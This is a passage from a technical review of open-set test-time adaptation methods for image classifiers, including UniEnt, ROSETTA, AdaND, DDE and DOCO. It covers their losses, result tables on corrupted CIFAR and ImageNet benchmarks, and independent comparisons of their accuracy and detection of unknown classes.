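|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise | 81.8 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | SVHN | 74.8 | 74.9 | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | 68.1 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Noise | 40.4 | 40.7 | 65.2 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | SVHN | 40.9 | 41.1 | 53.8 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet-C | Noise | 18.3 | 17.1 | 53.9 | 58.6 |
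| ImageNet-C | SVHN | 20.4 | 27.2 | 53.4 | 55.4 |

ReNC is clearly better than the rerun, which barely differs from no adaptation on the CIFAR data. But this is weak evidence against the original method, which scored higher than ReNC in all seven of these tests when it had its source statistics. The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, partly because ReNC updates the network on a batch before making predictions, whereas the 2023 method predicts first. Still, these results give developers no reason to give up class means and a covariance matrix if they can store them before deployment.

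Moving the prototypes helps most on ImageNet-C, where it raised the harmonic mean by 17 to 22 points with all three losses in place, compared with 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers. The classifier weights were also the poorest substitute for class means on ImageNet, so part of this gain probably comes from correcting poor initial prototypes rather than from adapting them to the corruption.

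Some of ReNC's lead over Tent comes from something other than its moving prototypes. Without them, and with entropy minimisation as its only loss, ReNC reached 86.1% on CIFAR-10-C with noise. Tent reached 50.6% with the same detector, also minimising entropy on the accepted images, so some other difference between the two set-ups must account for the 35-point gap. With a vision transformer, the competing methods did much better, and ReNC led the best of them by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

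The higher harmonic means on CIFAR-100-C came partly from trading rejection accuracy for known-class accuracy. With house numbers in the stream, known-class accuracy rose from 26.3% to 41.0%, but rejection accuracy fell from 91.7% to 78.2%. Rejection accuracy also fell when the unknown data were noise, Tiny ImageNet or CIFAR-10-C, and rose only with handwritten digits. Prototypes that shift toward the accepted images would produce this pattern if some of those images were unknown inputs.

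Lin and colleagues suggest that ReNC works because it keeps the target features closer to neural collapse. On CIFAR-10-C with noise, ReNC had the most tightly clustered features and the highest accuracy of all the methods they tested. But on ImageNet-C with noise, it raised known-class accuracy from 11.8% to 37.0% even though its features were less tightly clustered than the unadapted model's. The spread within classes, relative to the distance between classes, was 5.6 with ReNC and 3.8 without adaptation.

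## Opposite updates for the two groups, and ways to remove their conflict

ReNC leaves suspected unknown images out of its loss, so that loss doesn't train the model to be less confident about an image of a house number. UniEnt trains on those images too, lowering entropy for images its filter labels as known and raising it for the rest. If this works, the model gives a house number similar probabilities for all the known classes, and the image's OOD score goes up.

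### UniEnt's loss

UniEnt's filter, the Gaussian mixture described earlier, divides each batch into a known group $K$ and an unknown group $U$. Gao and colleagues then minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{x \in K} H(p(x)) - \lambda_1 \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} H(p(x)) - \lambda_2 H(\bar{p})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction over the whole batch, unknown images included. UniEnt+ uses the probability $\pi(x)$ that an image is known instead of a fixed group:

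$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \left[\pi(x) - \lambda_1(1 - \pi(x))\right] H(p(x)) - \lambda_2 H(\bar{p})$$

With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the bracket equals $2\pi - 1$, so an image with a 69% chance of being known has a weight of 0.38, and one with a 50% chance has a weight of 0.

The table shows what each part adds to Tent when SVHN-C makes up half of every batch. Accuracy is measured only on the known images, with no rejection step.

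| Images used in training | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | AUROC | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, entropy lowered (Tent) | 79.4 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 65.0 |
| Known group only, entropy lowered | 85.0 | 81.8 | 59.3 | 86.1 |
| Both groups, in opposite directions | 84.3 | 92.3 | 59.1 | 89.3 |

Leaving out the suspected unknown images produces all of the gain in accuracy and, on CIFAR-100-C, most of the gain in AUROC. Raising their entropy adds 10.5 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10-C and 3.2 on CIFAR-100-C, but slightly lowers accuracy. The third term of the loss may also contribute to the results in the middle row, since Zhao and colleagues report the same figures for a version that includes it.

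That third term seems to matter more for detection than the second. On CIFAR-100-C, raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1.0 raised AUROC only from 89.1% to 90.0%. The same change in $\lambda_2$ raised it from 87.0% to 94.5% but cut accuracy from 59.4% to 56.6%. One possible reason is that $\bar{p}$ includes the unknown images, so the model can spread the average prediction by becoming less certain about them. With OSTTA as the base method, the same increase in $\lambda_2$ cut accuracy from 58.7% to 43.9%, so this weight needs careful tuning.

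Raising entropy does little to correct confident mistakes, because the entropy gradient is nearly zero for confident predictions. If the model classifies a house number as a truck with 99.9% confidence, the update will hardly change that prediction, even if the filter correctly identifies the image as strongly out-of-distribution.

Gao and colleagues also ran the 15 corruptions ten times in a row without resetting the model. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's accuracy fell to 32.6%, while Tent with UniEnt kept 84.1%. Updating only the normalisation statistics gave 84.2%, so over these repeated runs UniEnt improved on that simpler method only in detection (88.5% AUROC against 80.4%).

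The results were less favourable for DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, on ImageNet-C. Adding UniEnt to Tent raised AUROC from 59.5% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 58.8%. Adding it to EATA, which learns only from images with low entropy and varied predictions and penalises changes to important weights, lowered accuracy by six points. OSCR still improved in both cases, so whether UniEnt helps depends on how much a user cares about rejection.

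UniEnt also needs large batches. Its OSCR on CIFAR-100-C was 56.3% with 200 images per batch but only 31.5% with eight, which is below the 39.9% of a model that doesn't adapt.

In 2025 Dong, Chatzi and Fink introduced AEO (adaptive entropy-aware optimization), which applies opposite entropy updates to multimodal data and sorts inputs by a fixed entropy threshold. Zhao and colleagues reran it on clips with video and sound. The known classes were seven actions, such as jumping, performed by humans, animals or cartoon characters. The unknown clips came from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of kitchen recordings. When a model trained on humans was tested on animals, AEO reached an AUROC of 75.1%, compared with 64.0% for UniEnt and 45.9% without adaptation. Accuracy was about 60% for both adapted models. When the model was trained on cartoon characters and tested on animals, UniEnt had higher AUROC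 and accuracy than AEO.

### When an image lands in the wrong group

Suppose a model gives a foggy image of a dog the probabilities 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "truck". If the filter puts the image in the known group, one entropy step of size 1 on the logits raises "dog" to 0.56. If the filter wrongly puts it in the unknown group and $\lambda_1$ is 1, the step lowers "dog" to 0.44. If the filter wrongly puts an image of a house number in the known group and the model's top class for it is "truck", the step makes the model more confident in "truck".

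These errors also cancel part of the correct training. Suppose there are equal numbers of known and unknown images, a share $e$ of each is put in the wrong group, and $\lambda_1 = 1$. The known images then receive a net $(1 - e) - e = 1 - 2e$ of the intended push towards confidence. An error rate of 24%, about the best that Zhao and colleagues could get from entropy on CIFAR-10-C, leaves 52% of the push. The 40% they found on Tiny-ImageNet-C leaves 20%. The remaining push is probably smaller in practice, because filters tend to misplace the known images with the least certain predictions, and those have larger entropy gradients than confident ones.

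Zhao and colleagues describe UniEnt's filter as a mixture fitted to energy scores, but Gao and colleagues use similarity to the source prototypes, measured with the frozen source model. The error rates above may therefore differ from UniEnt's own.

### Why entropy minimisation lengthens features

ROSETTA, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, starts from the geometry of the last layer. Without offsets, the logit for class $c$ is

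$$l_c = w_c \cdot z = \|w_c\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector. Adaptation leaves the weights $w_c$ fixed. A logit can therefore grow in only two ways: the feature vector gets longer, or it turns towards the weight vector. Zhao and colleagues argue that entropy minimisation mainly makes it longer.

The entropy derivative from earlier shows why length is such an easy route. Write $r = \|z\|$ and $s_c = \|w_c\|\cos\theta_c$, so that $l_c = r s_c$, and let $\bar{s} = \sum_c p_c s_c$. Then $\log p_c + H = r(s_c - \bar{s})$, and

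$$\frac{dH}{dr} = \sum_c \frac{\partial H}{\partial l_c}\, s_c = -r\sum_c p_c (s_c - \bar{s})^2$$

This is never positive, so lengthening the features lowers the entropy of every image, known or unknown, unless the image fits all the classes equally well. In the WideResNet-40 used in the CIFAR tests, the last normalisation layer is followed by a step that sets negative values to zero and then by an average. Doubling that layer's scales and shifts, which Tent trains, therefore doubles $z$ for every input.

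Entropy also falls when $z$ turns towards one class, so the derivation doesn't prove that length grows more than alignment. As evidence that it does, Zhao and colleagues measured feature lengths on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C. The lengths rose steadily during entropy minimisation and stayed stable without adaptation.

They conclude that this growth makes known and unknown images harder to separate. For example, if a foggy dog has logits (3, 1.5, 0.5) and a house number has logits (1.6, 1.2, 0.8), their highest probabilities are 0.77 and 0.47, so a fixed cutoff at 0.6 rejects the house number. If both feature vectors become three times as long, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.72, and the same cutoff accepts it. But the dog still has the larger top logit, 9 against 4.8. Multiplying all features by the same factor never changes the order of images by top logit, so it can't change the AUROC of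 that score. Tent's AUROC does fall in practice, so some features must lengthen more than others, or their directions must change as well.

### Aligning directions and shrinking features

ROSETTA keeps entropy minimisation on the known group and the term that spreads the average prediction. It replaces only entropy maximisation, using two new losses:

$$L = L_{known} + \gamma_1 L_{ang} + \gamma_2 L_{norm}$$

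$$L_{ang} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{x \in K}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_{\hat{y}} \cdot z}{\|\mu_{\hat{y}}\|\,\|z\|}\right), \qquad L_{norm} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U}\sum_j |z_j|$$

The angular loss turns the feature vector $z$ of each image in the known group towards the prototype $\mu_{\hat{y}}$ of its predicted class. The loss depends only on direction, so making $z$ longer doesn't reduce it. The prototypes start as the classifier's weight vectors, and after each batch, each prototype moves 0.5% of the way to the average feature vector of the images assigned to it.

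The norm loss shortens the features of images in the unknown group. If it halves the length of the house number's features, the logits become (0.8, 0.6, 0.4). The top probability drops from 0.47 to 0.40 and the energy score rises from −2.35 to −1.71, so the image looks more unknown by both measures.

Shrinking the features also raises entropy, as the derivative above shows, so ROSETTA still pushes the two groups in opposite directions. However, putting an input in the wrong group now has a different effect. If all the features of a misgrouped foggy dog shrank in proportion, it would keep its label, because its angles to the classes would stay the same. A gradient step on the actual loss instead subtracts the same amount from every positive feature. This can change the features' direction, as when (3, 1) becomes (2, 0), so the label can change too.

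ROSETTA may do worse than UniEnt when an unknown image is wrongly placed in the known group. If the model labels a house number "truck", ROSETTA still lowers its entropy, but also pulls it towards the truck prototype through the angular loss and uses it in the next update of that prototype.

### ROSETTA's results

Each cell gives accuracy on known images, then AUROC. All the learning methods use Tent as their base.

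| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated statistics | 84.2 / 80.4 | 57.2 / 72.5 | 37.0 / 61.1 | 43.6 / 55.9 |
| Tent | 79.4 / 65.4 | 54.7 / 65.0 | 29.0 / 49.8 | 45.8 / 51.3 |
| UniEnt | 84.3 / 92.3 | 59.1 / 89.3 | 37.2 / 63.9 | 47.5 / 56.3 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.0 / 93.2 | 58.6 / 91.4 | 37.3 / 63.8 | 46.9 / 55.9 |
| ROSETTA | 84.3 / 93.8 | 59.4 / 91.5 | 37.3 / 64.0 | 48.0 / 57.4 |

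ROSETTA matches or beats the better UniEnt variant in every column, but the margins are small, at most about one point of AUROC, on ImageNet-C. On Tiny-ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C, all three open-set methods are within three points of the AUROC obtained by updating statistics without any learning.

With EATA as the base, ROSETTA's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was two points higher than either UniEnt variant's. With OSTTA as the base, the trade-off between classification and detection that ROSETTA was meant to remove was still present. It classified better than UniEnt+ on both CIFAR datasets but detected unknown images less well, with an AUROC of 96.1% against 97.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 93.1% against 95.4% on CIFAR-100-C.

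The ablation shows the same conflict within ROSETTA. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the angular loss to entropy minimisation raised accuracy from 85.0% to 85.7% and AUROC from 81.8% to 85.6%. Adding the norm loss raised AUROC to 93.8% but lowered accuracy to 84.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the norm loss lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Because the angular loss raises accuracy slightly and the norm loss lowers it, total accuracy changes little when Zhao and colleagues increase the weight of both together.

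The premise behind the norm loss is also weaker than the loss's success suggests, because the loss seems to create much of the pattern it assumes. Early in the Tiny-ImageNet-C stream, contrary to that premise, unknown images had slightly longer features than known ones. By the last corruption, after ROSETTA had adapted for a while, feature length separated the two groups with an AUROC of 71.1%.

The filter puts part of each batch in the unknown group even when the stream contains no unknown images. In that setting, ROSETTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 84.0%, compared with 85.9% for plain Tent and 83.3% for UniEnt. On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA was the most accurate of the three, with 47.0% against 45.9% for Tent and 44.5% for UniEnt. When unknown images were a fifth as common as known ones on CIFAR-100-C, UniEnt+ had a slightly higher OSCR than ROSETTA (57.2% against 56.6%).

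Zhao and colleagues also tested pixel labelling on road scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Compared with Tent, ROSETTA improved the average overlap between predicted and true regions by at most 0.25 points. Adding it to AEO increased the time per batch from 2.29 to 2.52 seconds.

### Freezing the classifier and training a detector

In all these methods, a sorting error can affect the classifier. AdaND, the method of Cao and colleagues, prevents this by never updating the classifier, which is again CLIP, a vision-language model trained on a very large collection of pictures paired with text.

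AdaND adds a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image features, with one output for "known" and one for "unknown". The training labels for this layer come from the frozen model:

1. CLIP computes its highest softmax probability for each image, and the two-group threshold turns that score into a label, known or unknown.
2. After every 128 images, the system takes a gradient step that fits the linear layer to these labels.
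3. For the first ten steps, or about 1,280 images, the system uses CLIP's decisions as its answers. After that it uses the linear layer, with a two-group threshold of its own.
4. If the answer is "known", the frozen CLIP classifier supplies the class.

The layer can be more accurate than the labels it learns from if CLIP's mistakes are scattered. Suppose CLIP wrongly accepts 10% of house numbers, but the features of all house numbers lie close together. A linear boundary can't separate the wrongly accepted ones from the rest, so it puts nearly all house numbers on the unknown side. But if CLIP accepts every pickup as a truck, the mistake is systematic and the layer learns it.

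The table compares AdaND with the frozen CLIP model and the two-group threshold. The unknown images show plants and animals, scenes (from two collections), and textures, and are equal in number to the known images. Wrongly rejected known images count as errors. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify.

| Known images | CLIP: known-class accuracy | Rejection accuracy | Harmonic mean | AdaND: known-class accuracy | Rejection accuracy | Harmonic mean |
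|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 53.4 | 82.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 92.3 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33.4 | 79.3 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 83.2 | 53.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 34.2 | 77.8 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |

Both halves of the table use the same classifier. The entire gain in known-class accuracy, almost nine points on ImageNet, therefore comes from the detector rejecting fewer images that CLIP would have labelled correctly.

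As described earlier, the two-group threshold splits a stream even when every image in it is known. AdaND addresses this by inserting one image of Gaussian noise after every eight real ones, so that the stream always has a second group. In the earlier example with five known images scoring 0.10 to 0.30, adding a noise image that scores 0.95 moves the best cut to just below the noise image's score, and the rule accepts all five known images.

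On an ImageNet stream with no unknown images, the noise mattered more than any other part of the design. Known-class accuracy was 47.7% for frozen CLIP, 37.5% with the trained detector alone, and 64.0% with the detector and the noise. On mixed streams, the noise raised known-class accuracy from 60.6% to 62.2% but lowered rejection accuracy from 91.7% to 88.7%, so their harmonic mean barely changed.

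Noise could make the rule accept some unknown images it would otherwise reject. Suppose two unknown images that score 0.40 and 0.45 are added to the five known ones. Without noise, the rule correctly cuts between 0.30 and 0.40. With a noise image at 0.95, the best cut is above 0.45, and the rule accepts both unknown images. Noise is so easy to tell from photographs that it can make a pickup look familiar by comparison. Scenes and textures are a fairly lenient test of this problem.

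AdaND adds little time or memory to frozen CLIP because no gradient passes through CLIP. It took 0.127 seconds to process one image, compared with 0.113 for frozen CLIP, and memory use rose from 3.80 to 3.83 GiB. In batches of 128, Tent took more than twice as long per image as AdaND and used 15 GiB, compared with 4.6 for AdaND.

The amount of accuracy lost depends on what adaptation could have achieved. On CIFAR-10, frozen CLIP had a known-class accuracy of 82.6%, and Tent reached 90.3% when Cao and colleagues let it learn only from images that truly belonged to known classes. A better detector can recover the part of that gap that comes from wrongly rejected images, but it can't correct misclassifications, such as a dog that CLIP labels "cat".

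### Gaussian models in place of training

*Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AdaND ignores how the test images of each class are distributed, needs many images before its detector is reliable, and slows the system down by training online. The complaint about speed looks overstated given the timings above, at least for single images. The complaint about needing many images is plausible, since AdaND uses CLIP's own decisions for its first ten updates.

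Their method, DDE, keeps CLIP frozen and takes no gradient steps. To detect unknown images, it uses negative labels, which are words from a large vocabulary whose meanings are far from the known classes. With $w_i$ for the text features of the $C$ known classes, $\tilde{w}_j$ for those of the $M$ negative labels and $\tau$ for a temperature, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z \cdot w_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z \cdot w_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{z \cdot \tilde{w}_j/\tau}}$$

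A high value means "known". Images with very high scores go into one store and images with very low scores into another.

DDE then uses the two stores to find which negative labels are useful. For each label, it subtracts the average probability over the stored known images from the average over the stored unknown ones. Suppose "numeral" gets 0.10 on the unknown images and 0.001 on the known ones, while "road" gets 0.02 and 0.03 because roads often appear with trucks. DDE keeps "numeral" and drops "road", which would have made real trucks look unknown.

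The other half of the method improves classification. For each class $k$, DDE fits two Gaussian distributions to confidently known images. The inclusion distribution covers images for which $k$ is CLIP's first choice, and the exclusion distribution covers those for which it is the second. An image labelled "cat" with "dog" as the runner-up thus counts towards inclusion for cats and exclusion for dogs. Each distribution, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, gives a score

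$$f_k(z) = \mu_k^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} z - \frac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}\mu_k + \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the assumed share of the class. The logit for class $k$ then becomes

$$\frac{z \cdot w_k}{\tau} + \alpha_t\left(f_k^{in}(z) - \beta f_k^{ex}(z)\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ grows with the number of images seen, up to a limit, so the decision depends on CLIP's text comparison at first and increasingly on the Gaussian models later.

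The formula for $f_k$ is exact only when all the classes share one covariance matrix. With a separate matrix for each class, the Gaussian density has two more terms that differ between classes, and DDE leaves them out. For example, two equally common classes with a mean of zero and very different spreads would get equal scores on every image. So $f_k$ is a useful heuristic rather than the probability that the model's assumptions imply.

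Zhu and colleagues report that DDE improves the harmonic mean on ImageNet by 3.7 points and reduces FPR@TPR95 by 6.2 points. DDE avoids gradients, but its two full covariance matrices per class contain 524 million numbers in total for 1,000 classes and 512-dimensional features. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, too few to determine each matrix, so DDE adds a small constant to the diagonal before inverting the matrix.

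DDE is less rigid than AdaND because its class distributions follow the test images. If the features of foggy dog photographs all lie to one side of the text embedding for "dog", the inclusion distribution moves there. But CLIP's first choice of class determines which distribution an image updates. If fog makes CLIP classify most dogs as cats, their features go into the cat distribution and reinforce the error.

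### Removing the shift before judging

In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) propose DOCO (short for domain compensation), which tries to undo the corruption before deciding which images are unknown. They study a continual open-set stream, in which one corruption follows another without a reset and known and unknown images share the current corruption.

The model is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors called tokens. DOCO inserts eight extra tokens, the prompt, before the patch tokens. With 768 numbers in each, training changes 6,144 numbers, while the network and its classifier stay frozen. Before deployment the developers record the mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$ of the source features, using 300 unlabelled images. Each batch then goes through the following steps:

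1. The system computes features with the current prompt and measures each image's distance to the nearest class weight vector.
2. It splits these distances into two groups by k-means clustering, and the group nearer to the classes counts as known.
3. It classifies the known group and takes one gradient step on the prompt, using that group only.
4. It runs the other images through the network again with the new prompt, and takes their predictions and OOD scores from this second pass.

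The first batch gets 50 gradient steps to give the prompt a reasonable start. The loss is

$$L = \|\mu - \mu_S\|_2 + \|\sigma - \sigma_S\|_2 + \beta\,\|A_{prompt} - A_{raw}\|_F$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the known group's features with the prompt, and each matrix $A$ contains the cosine similarities between all pairs of images in the group, with and without the prompt.

The earlier coordinates for dogs and wolves show how wolves in the known group distort the correction. Clear dogs are at (0, 0), a clear wolf is at (1, 0), and fog adds (0, 4) to both. If the known group contains only foggy dogs, matching its mean to the source subtracts (0, 4). The same correction moves the foggy wolf to (1, 0), where it stands out from the dogs again. If half of the group are wolves, the mean is (0.5, 4), and the correction puts dogs at (−0.5, 0) and wolves at (0.5, 0), equally far from the source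 dogs.

The similarity term stops the prompt from distorting the features to make, for example, a batch of only dogs and cats match statistics from 1,000 classes. However, the term is hard to reconcile with treating fog as a vector added to every feature. If a dog is at (1, 0) and a cat is at (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (3, 3) to both moves them to (4, 3) and (3, 4), which raises the similarity to 0.96. The ideal correction would return it to 0, but the similarity term penalises that change. The term still helped in the ablation, so the compromise apparently works.

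The next table gives accuracy on known images and AUROC, averaged over six sources of unknown images, which make up half of the stream. LAION-C has six severe artificial distortions, including mosaics, stickers and geometric shapes. UniEnt+ runs on top of EATA here. DPCore also trains prompt tokens but has no filter for unknown classes.

| Method | ImageNet-C: accuracy | AUROC | LAION-C: accuracy | AUROC |
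|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.8 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 55.2 |
| UniEnt+ | 57.8 | 77.0 | 23.8 | 60.8 |
| DPCore | 54.1 | 76.2 | 23.1 | 61.7 |
| DOCO | 61.5 | 82.7 | 25.4 | 64.9 |

Yang and colleagues summarise accuracy and AUROC by their harmonic mean, which on ImageNet-C rises from 56.4% without adaptation to 70.1% with DOCO. Training the prompt on all the images, without splitting them, already gives 67.6%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on separating known from unknown images. Splitting the batch without the second pass gives only 65.9%, so the filter helps only if the suspected unknown images also benefit from the new prompt. Some of them actually belong to known classes, and the second pass gives those another chance at the right label.

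DOCO also remained competitive on ImageNet-C without unknown images, with 60.6% accuracy compared with 58.1% for Tent and 61.7% for DPCore. Splitting the images when none are unknown does little harm to accuracy, because an image wrongly placed in the unknown group still receives a class label and is left out of only one update.

DOCO trains few numbers but still needs a lot of time and memory, because the gradient has to travel back through the whole network to reach the prompt. On ImageNet-C, it took 1.9 times as long as Tent and used 16.6 GB of memory, compared with Tent's 10.1 GB. UniEnt+ took 1.4 times as long as Tent and used 13.9 GB.

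### When the shift is large

A frozen filter measures how far each image is from the clean training images, so the effect of heavy fog can outweigh the difference between a dog and a wolf. Lee, Lee and Lee found on CIFAR-100-C that UniEnt's filter has this problem even though its classifier adapts.

AdaND and DDE depend on CLIP having seen enough variety in training to cope with the new conditions. It mostly has for sketches and renditions, but AdaND's rejection accuracy was slightly lower than frozen CLIP's in two of the harder pairings: 74.4% against 75.6% for textures among sketches, and 72.1% against 75.1% for one of the scene collections among ImageNet-A photographs. The linear layer can't average out CLIP's mistakes once they become systematic. Freezing the classifier also rules out updating its normalisation statistics, the correction for corruption that takes the least computation.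 In tests by Gao and colleagues, this update raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 28.2% to 43.6%, even with unknown images making up half of the stream.

DOCO applies the adapted prompt to the images before splitting them into the two groups, so the split can improve as the prompt does. When a new corruption begins, the prompt has been trained only on earlier ones. Still, Yang and colleagues tested six orders of corruptions and found that features from the first batch were closer to the source statistics with the prompt than with the unadapted model. A bad split could also train a bad prompt, which would then make the next split worse.

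On LAION-C, DOCO classified only a quarter of the known images correctly, and its AUROC on SSB-Hard, a set of unknown classes that closely resemble ImageNet's, was 53.7%, compared with 54.8% for the unadapted model.

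## What independent tests of current methods found

Most of the figures so far come from papers that propose a method and compare it with older ones. Li and Shelhamer instead ran five existing methods (Tent, SAR, OSTTA, SoTTA and UniEnt) under a single protocol. They also tested a small change of their own to the model's output, and Shelhamer is a co-author of Tent. SAR skips images with high-entropy predictions or unstable gradients. It was designed to keep adaptation stable with small batches and changing conditions, not to protect against unknown classes.

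Li and Shelhamer took the unknown images from SVHN-C or CIFAR-100-C for the CIFAR-10-C tests, and from ImageNet-O-C or corrupted textures for the ImageNet-C tests. Half the images in each batch were known and half were unknown, all with the same corruption at severity 5. Batches had 200 images for CIFAR and 64 for ImageNet. The model was reset before each of the 15 corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, but on ImageNet-C it kept its changes from one corruption to the next. The main ImageNet model was an ordinary ResNet-50.

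The researchers turned a confidence score into decisions by trying a range of thresholds and keeping the one with the highest mixed accuracy, the plain average of known-class accuracy and rejection accuracy. They chose thresholds once on the 15 test corruptions, which no deployed system could do, and once on the four corruptions reserved for tuning. The thresholds were the same both times. The results are therefore realistic for a developer who has labelled examples of unknown images to tune on, but many developers won't have any.

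### Better accuracy, worse detection

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C. Accuracy is measured only on the known images, with no rejection step. The last column is OSCR divided by accuracy, which gives the probability that a correctly classified known image is scored as more familiar than a random unknown one.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR | OSCR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
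| No adaptation | 81.7 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 83.7 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 74.8 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 73.8 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 74.5 | 67.5 | 79.3 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 80.9 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| UniEnt | 84.6 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 91.5 |

Tent raised accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered OSCR by 4.7. Accuracy doesn't reflect the drop in OSCR because it depends only on which class the model ranks first for each known image. The model could become completely confident about every house number without changing its accuracy. SoTTA has the highest accuracy of these methods and UniEnt the lowest, but UniEnt has the higher OSCR of the two.

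Using a threshold to reject unknown images also lowers accuracy on known ones. With entropy as the score and wrongly rejected known images counted as errors, Tent's best threshold gave a known-class accuracy of 70.2% and a rejection accuracy of 59.8%. UniEnt scored 65.2% and 89.5%, so rejecting nine in ten house numbers lowered its known-class accuracy by 19 points. SoTTA scored 73.0% and 44.0%, for a mixed accuracy of 58.5%, which is poor because a system that rejects everything scores 50%.

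### What the filters let through

Li and Shelhamer also checked the filter that each method uses to choose its training images. The last column below gives a range for the share of admitted images that were unknown. The low end assumes that every known image passes the filter, and the high end assumes that only correctly classified known images do.

| Method | Known-class accuracy | Rejection accuracy | Unknown share of admitted images |
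|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt | 68.5 | 77.0 | 19–25% |
| SoTTA | 61.4 | 68.0 | 24–34% |
| OSTTA | 52.0 | 52.6 | 32–48% |
| SAR | 81.9 | 9.0 | 48–53% |

SAR's filter rejected only 9% of the unknown images, which were house numbers, so they made up about half of the images it admitted. SAR still had a higher OSCR than the unadapted model, so its advantage over Tent can't come from keeping unknown images out. OSTTA's filter did little better than chance on unknown images, for which the model's confidence can also rise.

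The entropy of UniEnt's trained model separated strong from weak out-of-distribution inputs better than the filter used to train it. Mixed accuracy was 77.4% with the best entropy threshold and 72.8% with the filter, although the threshold was chosen using labels.

SoTTA's result is harder to explain. Its filter is a threshold on the highest softmax probability, yet its mixed accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 56.7% for the "best" threshold on the same score. The search for the best threshold may have missed very strict values, or SoTTA's filter may have used predictions from a different stage of adaptation.

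### Near and far unknown classes

Li and Shelhamer conclude that unknown classes similar to the known ones are harder to reject but reduce known-class accuracy less. The accuracy columns below, again measured without rejection, support the second point.

| Method | Accuracy, no unknown images | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy, SVHN-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C | AUROC, SVHN-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
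| No adaptation | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Tent | 87.9 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| SoTTA | 87.7 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 77.7 | 68.1 |
| OSTTA | 87.7 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 77.6 | 74.5 |
| SAR | 86.5 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| UniEnt | 83.8 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 81.5 | 87.2 |

Every adapted model was more accurate with CIFAR-100-C images in the stream than with images of house numbers. A likely reason is that the statistics of the CIFAR-100-C images help correct for the corruption, as with the foggy pickups.

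SAR and UniEnt did better with CIFAR-100-C as the source of unknown images than with no unknown images. UniEnt's gain may instead come from its filter, which splits every batch in two and so, when there are no unknown images, trains the model to be less certain about some known ones. The streams may also have differed in length. If the batch size stayed at 200, adding 10,000 unknown images doubled the number of updates.

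The claim about rejection doesn't hold for every method. The unadapted model detected the two kinds of unknown image about equally well. Tent and SoTTA made house numbers much harder to detect but left detection of CIFAR-100-C roughly unchanged, so with these two methods the less similar classes were harder to reject. Only UniEnt was clearly better on house numbers, presumably because its filter can find them more easily, which lets the method train on them.

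The accuracy pattern also appeared on ImageNet-C, where OSTTA's accuracy was 40.6% without unknown images, 38.3% with ImageNet-O-C and 35.2% with textures. No method gained from the similar classes on ImageNet-C.

### Failures on ImageNet-C

Tent collapsed on ImageNet-C even without unknown classes. Its accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted ResNet-50, and it fell to 5.6% when ImageNet-O-C was added to the stream and 2.5% with textures. About two thirds of the 12.6-point loss with ImageNet-O-C, relative to the unadapted model, would have happened without the unknown images. SoTTA reached only 6.8% without unknown images. A plausible cause is the long run of corruptions without a reset, because errors from earlier corruptions carry over to later ones.

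The ResNet-50 failed to detect unknown images in ImageNet-O-C even before adaptation. Its AUROC was 43.5%, meaning it tended to score unknown images as more familiar than known ones. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, the adapted versions with batch normalisation and an ordinary softmax output ranged from 41.0% for SAR to 50.1% for UniEnt. ImageNet-O is especially hard for this network because its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 confidently mistook for known classes.

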